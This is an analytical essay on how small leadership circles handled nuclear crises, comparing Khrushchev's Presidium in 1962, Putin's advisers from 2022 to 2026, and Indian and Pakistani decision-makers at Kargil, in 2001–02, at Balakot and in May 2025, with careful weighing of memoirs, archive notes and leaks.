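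On 21 May 1962, just back from Bulgaria, Khrushchev proposed to the Presidium that the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly and announce them afterwards. Malin's notes of the meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), record only what Khrushchev said. He wanted a defence treaty with Fidel Castro and Soviet command of the missiles, and he called the plan "an offensive policy".

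The Presidium adopted the plan three days later. The archive's summary treats the two meetings as a sign that Khrushchev had trouble getting approval. But on 21 May he had told his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, to do the calculations, so the Presidium may only have been waiting for the staff work.

Malin's note of the second meeting, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, is two lines long. General Semyon Ivanov of the General Staff wrote a longer account in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (Ivanov, 1962). He recorded that every member spoke, including Mikoyan, and that they approved the plan "entirely and unanimously" provided that Castro agreed.

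Mikoyan's doubts appear only in later accounts. The historian Raymond Garthoff noted in *Cuban Missile Crisis: The Soviet Story* that Khrushchev mentioned several discussions among the "collective leadership" in his memoirs but not who said what, and that Mikoyan's son Sergo had since supplied details. According to Sergo, his father expected Castro to refuse the missiles and the Americans to find them. The expected refusal would explain how Mikoyan could join a unanimous vote despite his doubts, since he could support the plan without expecting it to go ahead.

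Castro agreed to accept the missiles. By Mikoyan's later account, Biryuzov returned from Cuba in June and assured the Presidium that palm trees would hide them. Mikoyan, who had toured the island in 1960, recalled thinking this was nonsense. The members present signed the plan anyway.

Khrushchev also kept the plan from people who could have told him how Washington would react. Ambassador Dobrynin assured Robert Kennedy in September that the weapons in Cuba were defensive. According to The New York Review of Books, he believed this because nobody had told him about the ballistic missiles. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, claimed in his memoirs that he had privately warned Khrushchev of a "political explosion" in the United States, but he published them a quarter of a century later, and hindsight may have shaped his account.

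### The night of 22 October

At about seven in the evening on 22 October 1962, Khrushchev had the Presidium members summoned to the Kremlin by telephone. According to *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962* (Fursenko, 2006), Mikoyan asked why, and Frol Kozlov, Khrushchev's right-hand man, answered that Kennedy was about to make an important announcement about Cuba. The members met at ten, four hours before the speech, and had to guess what it would contain.

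Malinovsky thought it was probably an election stunt and that an invasion could not begin for at least another day. Khrushchev was gloomier. "The tragic thing — they can attack, and we will respond," he said, according to the notes for that night in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, adding that this could grow into a large-scale war. He then went through the possible replies himself. Moscow could announce its treaty with Cuba, declare that all the weapons belonged to the Cubans, or use tactical nuclear weapons (short-range battlefield weapons) while holding back the missiles that could reach American cities.

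The notes then list possible instructions for General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba. Under these, his forces were not to use atomic weapons at first, but could use tactical ones if American troops landed from the air. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, because otherwise the Americans would have grounds for using atomic weapons.

Mikoyan is the hero of the best-known account of this meeting. According to the abstract of Fursenko's article, he calmed Khrushchev and discredited the forceful Malinovsky, and a good outcome is hard to imagine without him. Malin's notes list Mikoyan among the speakers but record nothing he said, and the only plea for delay they record is Malinovsky's. Fursenko and his co-author Timothy Naftali drew on recollections that Mikoyan dictated in January 1963. He recorded them much sooner after the events than most memoirists do, but he already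 knew that restraint had worked. He probably did argue for restraint, but it is unproven that he stopped a nuclear order Khrushchev would otherwise have sent.

The order sent to Pliev that night was stricter than the first idea. He was to prepare to fight with everything he had, but without nuclear weapons, even tactical ones. On 27 October Moscow repeated that he could not use them without its permission. The group had moved towards caution within a few hours, either because someone argued for it or because of the text of Kennedy's speech, which arrived about an hour before he gave it.

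The Presidium adjourned when the text arrived and met again at ten in the morning. It recalled the ships still far from Cuba, including those carrying the longest-range missiles. It let the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was close to the island and had nuclear warheads aboard, head for the nearest port. It also sent on four submarines, including B-59.

Khrushchev's son Sergei remembered this differently. In *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World*, published in American Heritage, he writes that his father ordered the ships to press on, then turned them round on 24 October, minutes before a clash. The notes place the recall a day earlier. That version is more to Khrushchev's credit, since he reversed himself before he was forced to.

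### Three letters in three days

Malin and Aleksei Serov both took notes when the Presidium met on 25 October, and both sets are in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In Malin's notes, Khrushchev tells colleagues to dismantle the missile sites in return for an American promise to leave Cuba alone, and to write to Kennedy "as dictated". Serov recorded much that Malin left out, including Khrushchev's reasons. In Serov's notes, Khrushchev insists that the offer is not capitulation, "because if we fire, they will also fire". He argues that the Soviet Union can hit America from its own territory and that the missiles have already done their job by drawing the world's attention to Cuba. He also jokes about Kennedy's fright, and at one point comes close to admitting his own, saying "we began and got cold feet".

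Everyone endorsed Khrushchev, but the Presidium did change smaller things that day. It accepted Mikoyan's proposal that the Soviet delegate at the United Nations vote for a neutral resolution instead of abstaining, and it replaced the foreign ministry's draft reply to U Thant, the UN secretary-general, with a short acceptance.

Khrushchev probably drafted his letter of 26 October, which offered to remove the missiles from Cuba in exchange for a promise not to invade, without a Presidium meeting. The Presidium's session on the 25th produced protocol 61 and the session on the 27th produced protocol 62, which leaves no recorded session between them. Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote that the first draft also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy. In his account, Khrushchev crossed out that demand to make agreement easier after a report arrived that a New York journalist,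 Warren Rogers, was going to Florida to cover an invasion. He then sent the letter to his colleagues for approval.

By the next morning, Sergei continued, a Soviet diplomat had taken Rogers to lunch and heard that the invasion was off, and Khrushchev regretted his haste. Malin's notes don't confirm the deleted passage, but they do show Khrushchev more confident on 27 October. He told the Presidium he did not think the Americans would bring themselves to attack, although he could not guarantee it. If he could also get rid of their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "then we will end up victorious". According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, all the comrades supported him, he dictated the letter, and Moscow radio read it out at five in the afternoon, with no mention of Pakistan.

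Khrushchev seems to have demanded more because he was less frightened than the day before. Gossip from one journalist may have helped change his mind both times.

On 28 October Khrushchev also dictated the acceptance and a letter to Castro. The meeting notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive begin with an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked, then record the agreement to dismantle the sites. Dobrynin's report of Robert Kennedy's promise about Turkey appears only in the notes on the continuation of the meeting. This sequence fits the view that Khrushchev had already decided, although his aide Oleg Troyanovsky remembered reading the report to him while the discussion was still going on.

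### Restraint, ratification and the reckoning of 1964

Over four days, Khrushchev proposed an offer to withdraw, then a demand for more in return, and then a settlement that left out that demand in public. The Presidium endorsed each one. Some members may have been relieved by the retreat, and they had good reasons to support it on its merits. But the Presidium approved three positions in a row because Khrushchev had changed his mind, so it was mostly ratifying his decisions. The one plausible exception is the night of 22 October.

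In October 1964 the same colleagues removed Khrushchev. A long indictment drafted beforehand blamed him for insisting on putting missiles in Cuba and taking the world to the edge of nuclear war. His opponents never read it out to the Central Committee, and they talked far more about farming, his frequent reorganisations and his rudeness to them than about the missiles. Mikoyan was almost alone in suggesting that Khrushchev keep one of his posts.

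Several of the men who accused Khrushchev of recklessness had signed the plan themselves. They could punish the gamble two years later, but they had done little to examine it beforehand. A leader who knows that his colleagues can dismiss him may avoid gambles without being warned, and Khrushchev's colleagues had tried to remove him in 1957. There is no record that the risk of dismissal restrained him in October 1962, and it did not stop him from proposing the plan that May.

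### Who knew before the invasion of Ukraine

No notes like Malin's are available for Vladimir Putin's meetings. Outsiders rely on official broadcasts, news reports citing unnamed sources, and intelligence that Western governments chose to release.

On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Russian television showed a Security Council meeting in which Putin asked the members, one by one, whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as states. He said he had not discussed their answers with them in advance. Sergei Naryshkin, head of the foreign intelligence service, suggested giving the West a last chance, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the regions part of Russia, and Putin told him that this was not the question.

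Nobody opposed recognition, and nobody discussed an invasion on camera. The Kremlin chose what to broadcast, so the meeting is poor evidence of how Putin takes advice in private. It better shows what he wanted officials to share responsibility for, and how nervous an experienced spy chief could become when he sensed that he had given the wrong answer.

A year after the invasion of Ukraine, the Financial Times reported, citing people close to the Kremlin, that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had learned of it only hours before it started. By most accounts the few who knew earlier included the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, and some security officials. The Washington Post, citing Ukrainian and Western officials, reported that the branch of Russia's security service responsible for Ukraine had told the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv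 would fall quickly. In March 2022 the White House declassified a finding that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. The White House had an obvious interest in embarrassing Putin and his advisers, but the invasion plan also suggests that he was poorly informed, because the fairly small force he sent towards Kyiv could take the city only if hardly anyone resisted.

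Nuclear signalling, meaning words, alerts or exercises that remind an adversary of nuclear weapons, began with the invasion of Ukraine. *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, from the German institute SWP, records Putin's warning that day to anyone who tried to interfere. On 27 February he sat at the end of a long table and told Shoigu and Gerasimov to put Russia's deterrent forces on "a special mode of combat duty", citing sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders. Neither man discussed the order on camera. The phrase did not match any alert level that Western specialists knew. Shoigu reported the next day that the command posts had extra staff, and American officials said they saw no change in the forces themselves. Either the order was mainly for show, or Putin's officers carried it out in the mildest way they could.

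### Autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv and threatened some 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson, who had the Dnipro river behind them. American intelligence then picked up senior Russian officers discussing when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon. The National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, collects accounts of what followed, nearly all of which originated with American officials. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the officers' conversations on 2 November. The journalist Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), which also relies on unnamed sources, reports that the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use rose from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50.

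The 50 per cent figure was the chance that Putin would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine surrounded and destroyed the Russian army at Kherson. Russia withdrew that army in November, so nobody can check the figure. William Burns, then director of the CIA, confirmed on the record in 2024 that he had seen "a genuine risk".

According to the leaks, Putin did not take part in the intercepted conversations. The newsletter argues that this means little, because Russian generals would not dare to explore such a question unless they believed their president wanted it. That may be so, but the argument rests on the character of the regime, and general staffs plan for many things their leaders never ask for. American officials disagreed about whether they were hearing intentions or routine planning.

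Americans had made a similar guess in 1962, when a KGB officer in Washington, Aleksandr Feklisov, seemed to offer the journalist John Scali a deal. ExComm took it for a message from Khrushchev, an easy assumption to make when one man decides everything. According to Fursenko and Naftali's account for the Cold War International History Project, Feklisov later said that the Kremlin had not sent him and that Scali had proposed the terms, which Scali disputed.

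Washington sent its warnings through several officials. On 21 October, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told Shoigu that the United States would reconsider all the limits it had observed in Ukraine if Russia used a nuclear weapon of any size. Shoigu replied that he did not like threats. Woodward is the source for this wording, though both governments confirmed that the two men spoke. General Milley called Gerasimov a few days later, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, used private channels to the Kremlin.

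India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had told Putin in September that this was not an era of war, and on 26 October his defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear weapons. China's leader, Xi Jinping, opposed nuclear threats publicly in early November. The newsletter treats these statements as proof that Washington's fears were not simply of its own making. But it also describes how Washington enlisted Beijing and Delhi, so their statements were hardly independent evidence.

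Putin said on 27 October that a nuclear strike in Ukraine would make no sense, politically or militarily. Xi's public warning came a week later, so it cannot have caused Putin's statement, though Xi may have said the same in private earlier. There were also military reasons not to strike. Ukraine's troops were spread out, and the fallout would have landed on territory that Putin had just declared Russian.

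American officials told The New York Times in September that Putin was refusing his commanders' requests to retreat from Kherson. On 9 November, Shoigu approved the retreat on television on the advice of General Sergei Surovikin. Putin did not appear. If the September leak was accurate, Putin took about six weeks to accept his commanders' advice and then let Shoigu announce the retreat.

### Signalling from 2024 to 2026

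Putin signed the revised nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, two days after news broke that President Joe Biden would let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. The old text had allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack only when the state's existence was in danger. The new text requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territory, and it treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre, had predicted a lower threshold in *The Ladder of Nuclear Escalation*.

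Threats of this kind had some effect on Biden's government. Yefimenko, in *Moscow's Coercive Nuclear Threats*, reports Sullivan's statement that the possibility of Russian nuclear use constrained the government's decisions. The threats seem to have less effect now. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that by late 2025 they had failed to intimidate President Donald Trump and had proved empty. *Krievijas kodolšantāža*, a December 2026 commentary in the Latvian daily nra.lv, called them predictable and banal.

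In October 2025, Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. On 12 May 2026 it launched a Sarmat intercontinental missile, and a week later it held a sudden three-day exercise with 64,000 soldiers and 13 submarines. During the exercise, its forces moved nuclear weapons to field storage in Belarus, according to Al Majalla's *Russia’s timely reminder of its vast nuclear arsenal* (2026).

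Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, connect both the missile test and the exercise to recent humiliations. Moscow had held its Victory Day parade on 9 May without military vehicles for fear of drones, and on 17 May hundreds of Ukrainian drones reached the capital. They concede that preparations for the missile test went back to March, so the link is to how loudly the Kremlin advertised it. The same caution should apply to the exercise, because moving 64,000 people takes longer than the two days between the drone attack and the start of the exercise.

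In late September 2026 several Russian embassies claimed that NATO was preparing to blockade Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and warned that Russia would defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. NATO denied any such plan. On 1 October Putin said that "everything is written correctly" in the warning but avoided saying whether he would use nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *'Playing a dangerous game'* (2026). The same day he called it essential that nobody ever use weapons of mass destruction, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026).

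In November Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and its allies had already made a "preventive nuclear attack" possible, but added that Putin would weigh the consequences carefully. The article came out the same week that German intelligence was reported to expect a possible Russian nuclear deployment in orbit by early 2027, which the Kremlin denied. Cole (2026) points out in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* that Medvedev regularly makes such threats.

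When an ambassador, a former president and Putin himself all make nuclear threats, they may be repeating one policy, or the first two may be competing to please Putin. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, observes that Russians may take a signal as a show of strength while Western voters take it as a real warning, and that Western governments then tend towards caution. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is less worried. Its *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* concludes what the title says, though it also describes how Russia expanded its nuclear depot in Kaliningrad. Years of empty threats are decent evidence that the next ordinary threat will be empty too, but much weaker evidence about a moment like Kherson, which has come up only once.

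### Does one-man rule make leaders worse informed?

Political scientists call a regime personalist when the ruler controls appointments and the security services so completely that no group of colleagues can dismiss him. Jessica Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) found that personalist rulers started more conflicts than other dictators, were more likely to lose the wars they fought, and were less likely to lose office afterwards. Putin fits the description well. The Soviet Union after Stalin is usually classed as a dictatorship in which colleagues can hold the leader to account, and Khrushchev's colleagues did remove him in 1964. But the decision to send missiles to Cuba is hard to square with the theory, because the colleagues who were supposed to check such a gamble signed the plan.

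A ruler may hear too little bad news because of fear, but also because of whom he appoints. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing an adviser who might betray him. An able adviser is better at judging when a plot would succeed, which makes him more dangerous, so a ruler who fears for his life may prefer someone loyal but mediocre. He then gets poor advice even if everyone around him is honest.

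Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) traces miscalculation to how a government organises advice, particularly whether officials share information with one another and can get it to the leader. Khrushchev sent Mikoyan to Cuba in 1960 to find out what Castro was like because nobody in Moscow knew. Elected leaders who distrust their officials sometimes exclude them too. Kennedy hid the Turkey deal from most of ExComm.

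A ruler without equals may find it easier to back down, but this is disputed. Weeks's earlier article, *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), argued that personalist rulers face little punishment at home for abandoning a threat, and reported that other states resist their threats more often, presumably for that reason. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that the standard data on such disputes include many cases in which nobody made a real threat. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) reason that leaders make concessions more readily when defeat would not remove them from office and losing office would not mean prison or death. Their argument suggests that a personalist ruler may find it harder to back down, because he has a great deal to fear from losing office even if he is hard to remove.

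Both leaders' behaviour fits this mixed picture. Khrushchev gave up the missiles within a week of Kennedy's speech. Putin gave up Kherson in about six weeks, but the war is in its fifth year. A ruler's power to reverse a policy on his own helps only if he learns that the policy is failing and thinks he can survive reversing it.

Khrushchev had an advantage that had little to do with his colleagues, because the worst news of the Cuban missile crisis reached him in Kennedy's own words, in a speech and a series of letters that no Soviet official could soften. In 2022, Austin warned Shoigu, Milley spoke to Gerasimov, and Burns flew to Ankara in November to warn Naryshkin. Each of the three Russians then had to decide how much to tell Putin.

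## How have small groups in India and Pakistan decided in nuclear crises?

In May 1999, Pakistan's generals decided how much to tell their prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, about a military operation they had already started. In India, a few ministers have usually made the main decisions and called in the service chiefs when they wanted them. Neither government has released minutes of its crisis meetings, so historians depend on interviews, memoirs and leaks, mostly from people defending their own conduct.

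### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. Four officers planned the operation: army chief General Pervez Musharraf, his chief of general staff, and the two commanders responsible for the area. Shahid Aziz, a general then serving in Pakistan's main intelligence agency (the ISI), said the four initially hid the details from most corps commanders, according to Dawn.

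The planners gave Sharif a detailed briefing on 17 May, when Indian newspapers were already reporting intruders. The journalist Nasim Zehra reconstructs it from interviews in *The making of the Kargil disaster*. An officer showed maps that had symbols but no text, which made the Line of Control hard to make out. He did not mention that Pakistani troops had crossed it. He predicted that guerrillas would draw Indian forces out of the Kashmir valley until India begged for talks. The planners assumed that the posts were impregnable, that India would not fight hard for them, and that no foreign government would press Pakistan to leave. Another general told Sharif he would go down in history for resolving Kashmir.

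The briefing included no alternative to continuing the operation. The foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, objected that the plan went against a declaration Sharif had signed with India in February, and that Washington would not support it. Another minister, a retired general who had commanded in the area, asked what would happen if India kept its troops in the valley and used aircraft instead. India began air strikes nine days later. The ISI's senior officers had doubts but said nothing, and Sharif went along with the plan.

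In Zehra's account, the defence secretary caught up with Sharif at a lift that evening and told him the army had crossed the Line of Control (LoC). Sharif answered, "Why a war? And who has crossed the LoC?" The next morning he asked Musharraf on whose authority he had acted. Musharraf took responsibility and offered to withdraw if ordered, but Sharif decided to support the army. Only three men were in the room, and Zehra's book came out nearly twenty years later, so the outline is probably more reliable than the dialogue.

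Musharraf maintained that he had briefed Sharif months earlier. According to Rediff, Sharif replied that one of those briefings was about tourism and another took place outdoors with tourists walking around. Sartaj Aziz, who attended a briefing in February, also contradicted Musharraf. But Zehra mentions a meeting in March at which Sharif approved a plan to "upgrade the freedom movement in Kashmir". Sharif probably agreed to something vague without knowing that it involved soldiers crossing the Line of Control. If Zehra is right about 18 May, he learned the truth that day and turned down an offer to withdraw.

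The secrecy also excluded people whose knowledge the planners needed. On 23 May senior air force and navy officers asked why nobody had consulted them when India might open new fronts. By then many people would have died in a sudden withdrawal, and some ministers feared that the army would blame them for a failure and seize power.

In New Delhi, decisions went to the Cabinet Committee on Security, made up of Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and a few senior ministers. The service chiefs attended but were not members. The air chief later said that he asked on 25 May whether his aircraft could cross the Line of Control, and that Vajpayee told him not to. This restriction made the fighting harder, because Indian forces could not cut the intruders' supply lines from behind, but it won India foreign sympathy. The army chief, General V. P. Malik, wrote in his memoir that he objected to publicly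 ruling out a crossing. Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, then said on television that the limit applied today but might not tomorrow.

### The meeting at Blair House

By July India had retaken some of the heights, and Sharif wanted a way out. American notes, now public and cited in Open's *Kargil and Clinton*, suggest that he asked for the 4 July meeting with President Bill Clinton. Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, attended the meeting at Blair House, the president's guest house. In *Farewell, Sandy Berger, the Clinton Man Who Stopped Armageddon* (2015), Riedel recalled that national security adviser Samuel Berger told Clinton that morning that he had "one shot" at getting Sharif to withdraw.

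Sharif tried more than once to have Riedel leave the room, according to Outlook India's *Excerpts*. He turned ashen when he learned that Clinton had a statement ready blaming the crisis entirely on Pakistan. He agreed that day to pull the troops back, and Musharraf overthrew him in October.

Riedel's most disputed claim, in *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2010, first published as a paper in 2002), is that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his own military was preparing nuclear missiles. Riedel wrote that Sharif seemed taken aback and said only that India was probably doing the same. In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf called any talk of preparing nuclear strikes preposterous, saying Pakistan could not yet deploy the weapons in the field.

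Riedel heard the conversation, so Clinton probably did ask the question. But the claim about the missiles rests on intelligence that the US government has not released, and moving missiles to protect them can look like preparing to fire them. If the intelligence was right, Sharif may have learned from Clinton what his own army was doing with its nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that Riedel also thought it was unclear who was in charge in Islamabad.

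### Why India held back in 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed militants based in Pakistan and mobilised its forces. Pakistan also mobilised, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other for ten months. War seemed close in January, and again in May after gunmen killed about thirty people at an Indian army camp.

According to a commentary in ThePrint, ministers wanted a limited action in Kashmir, but the army chief, General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, insisted on full mobilisation in case the fighting escalated. He later called limited air strikes on militant camps "totally futile". The army took about three weeks to get ready, and by then American diplomats were at work. In effect, Padmanabhan had replaced a small option with a large one that was slower to start and easier to postpone. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2025), a paper from the Indian army think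 tank CLAWS, says he himself thought the war would happen. It describes a cabinet committee of "hawks, doves and realists" in which Vajpayee had the final say.

The best evidence on the committee comes from *To the Brink* (Stolar, 2008), which is based on interviews with two of its former members and several officials. Mishra said the committee had unanimously decided to cross the border in January and that India was about to launch "a full scale war". Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, said there had been no risk of one. Vikram Sood, head of India's foreign intelligence service, had expected only a short, limited war and did not know whether anyone on the committee was considering a bigger one.

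Mishra and Singh also disagreed about when the danger ended. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president as well as its army chief, promised on television on 27 May 2002 to stop militants from operating abroad. Mishra thought the speech had ended the crisis. The next day Singh publicly called it "disappointing and dangerous". A few days later Pakistan blacked out towns in its part of Kashmir for fear of air raids. When Stolar raised this in 2006, Mishra could not understand why Pakistan had done it. Some of these contradictions may come from poor memory or old rivalries. But Singh's statement is on record, so Pakistan was hearing that matters had got worse, whatever Mishra privately believed.

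Mishra credits Musharraf's speeches with twice stopping an Indian attack. Musharraf gave the first on 12 January, after American officials had asked India to wait for it and offered assurances on his behalf. By May, India also had a military reason to hold back, because Pakistan had strengthened its defences. American accounts give much of the credit for ending the crisis to Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, who visited both capitals in June. Mishra and Sood thought his visit made little difference.

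Indian officials played down the nuclear danger, and Singh wrote that "a nuclear dimension just did not exist". They had a motive to do so, because if they had admitted fear, Pakistan would have learned that its threats worked. Sood's assumption that any war would have to be short and limited suggests that nuclear weapons did restrain India.

Some Indian officers were alarmingly confident. They told Stolar that they had expected to crush Pakistan's forces and attack its main roads and railways, and saw little nuclear risk in doing so. Yet in an interview published soon after the January crisis, Khalid Kidwai, the head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, or strangled its economy. Outsiders know much less about how Musharraf and his generals decided. Musharraf was both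 president and army chief, so there was no separate civilian leader to persuade.

### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. The cabinet committee met the next day, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the security forces had a free hand. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India described as a militant camp near Balakot, in Pakistan. Modi said in an interview that experts had considered postponing the raid because of bad weather, and that he had suggested clouds might hide the planes from radar. Clouds do little to hide aircraft from radar, so either nobody corrected him or he disregarded the correction.

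Pakistan's military spokesman then announced that Prime Minister Imran Khan had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, and told reporters he hoped they knew what that meant. Nobody has published an account of what its members discussed, so the announcement is much better evidence that Pakistan was sending a nuclear signal than that it was preparing its nuclear forces. On 27 February Pakistani aircraft struck back across the Line of Control, and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot.

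Reuters reported a few weeks later, citing unnamed officials, that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles and that Pakistan had promised to answer with three times as many. Ajay Bisaria, then India's envoy to Pakistan, later wrote that Pakistani officials had warned Western ambassadors of nine Indian missiles. The numbers differ, but people on both sides describe a threat. On 28 February Khan announced that Pakistan would free the pilot, which gave both governments a reason to stop.

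Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state during the confrontation, claimed in a 2023 memoir that it had come too close to nuclear war. In the account quoted by The Wire, a call from his Indian "counterpart" woke him in Hanoi. The counterpart believed that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons and said India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo then reached the Pakistani army chief, General Qamar Bajwa, who denied this and suspected India of preparing its own weapons. Pompeo wrote that American officials took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

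There are good reasons to doubt parts of Pompeo's account. He calls his Indian counterpart "him", but the foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. He may have been speaking to Modi's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, with whom he said he worked more closely. He also admits he does not know exactly how close the two countries came. CISS, a Pakistani institute, argues that Indian diplomats misinformed Washington. But it also accuses India of staging the Pulwama bombing, for which a group based in Pakistan had claimed responsibility. The Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis* notes that both countries are thought to store their warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft, which would slow any move towards nuclear use.

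Pompeo's story is therefore decent evidence that each government feared the other's preparations, but weak evidence that either was making any. Pompeo also called Bajwa Pakistan's "actual leader", although Khan was prime minister and chaired the National Command Authority.

### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-held Kashmir. A week later Modi told his defence minister, Doval and the service chiefs that the forces could choose the method, targets and timing of the response. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism and avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan then probably shot down several Indian aircraft. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) suggests that sparing Pakistan's air defences may have contributed to the losses. An Indian defence attaché said in June that political leaders had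 imposed this limit on targets, but his embassy complained that the press had taken him out of context.

Pakistan's National Security Committee, chaired by Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, authorised the armed forces to respond. Both countries sent drones over the next two nights, but Pakistan's military denied sending any. Many Pakistanis therefore saw India's retaliation as a fresh attack, and some members of the elite complained privately that their government should have hit back sooner. The denial may have increased pressure on the army to take larger action.

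For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. She concluded that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, which encouraged them to take bigger risks with conventional weapons.

On the night of 9–10 May India hit at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base, little more than a kilometre from the offices of the Strategic Plans Division. Pakistani security officials told reporters that the strike on Nur Khan increased their fear of a nuclear confrontation, according to The Independent. At about half past seven that morning, news agencies reported that Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. Shah, Shahzad and colleagues, reporting for Reuters,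 quote the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, as saying of the nuclear alarm, "There was no such concern."

Pakistan may have meant the announcement for Washington, a possibility that The Express Tribune's *Military notes of Indo-Pak conflict* also raises. But the Americans were already worried. Vice President J.D. Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May, but around noon Washington time the next day, he telephoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. CNN attributed the call to alarming intelligence, which officials have not described. The heaviest strikes and the report of the nuclear meeting came hours after the call.

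Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and seems to have won agreement to a ceasefire in that call or in one with Dar soon after. The Stimson Center points out that most of these conversations happened before Pakistan could have known what its missiles had hit.

### Who arranged the ceasefire?

Indian officials say the two armies arranged the ceasefire themselves. In the timeline they gave parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. on 10 May and got no answer. The two men agreed to stop firing at 3:30 p.m. Two hours later, President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire as the result of American mediation, and he later said he had used trade as an inducement. Rubio added that there would be talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India denied the mediation, the trade offer and the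 talks, while Pakistan thanked Trump and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize.

Each government had a reason to prefer its own version of how the ceasefire came about. India has insisted since 1972 that it will settle disputes with Pakistan without outsiders, while Pakistan wants outsiders involved in Kashmir. The officers did agree the ceasefire over their own hotline. But an Indian journalist close to Modi's government reported that Rubio had told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was willing to stop, so the Americans were at least carrying messages. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood argues that the two countries fail to use their own channels in a crisis and need outside help to find a face-saving exit.

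Another paper from the army think tank CLAWS (2025) describes the ceasefire as unacceptable to much of the Indian public and especially to the security establishment, who wanted a knockout blow. It compares the decision to stop with Vajpayee's restraint at Kargil.

### Civilian and military circles

Indian politicians have repeatedly set limits that officers disliked. They kept the forces on India's side of the Line of Control in 1999, put off a war the army was ready to fight in 2002, and stopped fighting in May 2025 when many officers thought India was winning. The military still had some influence on these decisions. Padmanabhan changed the options ministers had, and Modi let the forces pick their own targets. A small group of civilians can also be poorly coordinated, as the different beliefs of Mishra and Singh show.

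Kargil is Pakistan's clearest case of a military circle making a bad decision. Sharif's ministers asked sensible questions, but only after soldiers were on the mountains. Like Khrushchev's colleagues in the Presidium in 1962, they approved a gamble that someone else had designed, but the Presidium voted before the missiles were shipped to Cuba. Kargil also fits Sechser's finding that states under military rule start more conflicts, even though Pakistan had an elected government at the time.

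The later crises are harder to interpret. The army led Pakistan's response in 2019 and 2025, and both times Pakistan hit back and then stopped within days. It may even have helped that Pompeo and Rubio could talk directly to the army chief, who commanded the forces. But nobody has published a Pakistani account of those decisions as detailed as Zehra's book on Kargil, so a civilian's objection or an officer's doubt in 2025 could easily have gone unrecorded.

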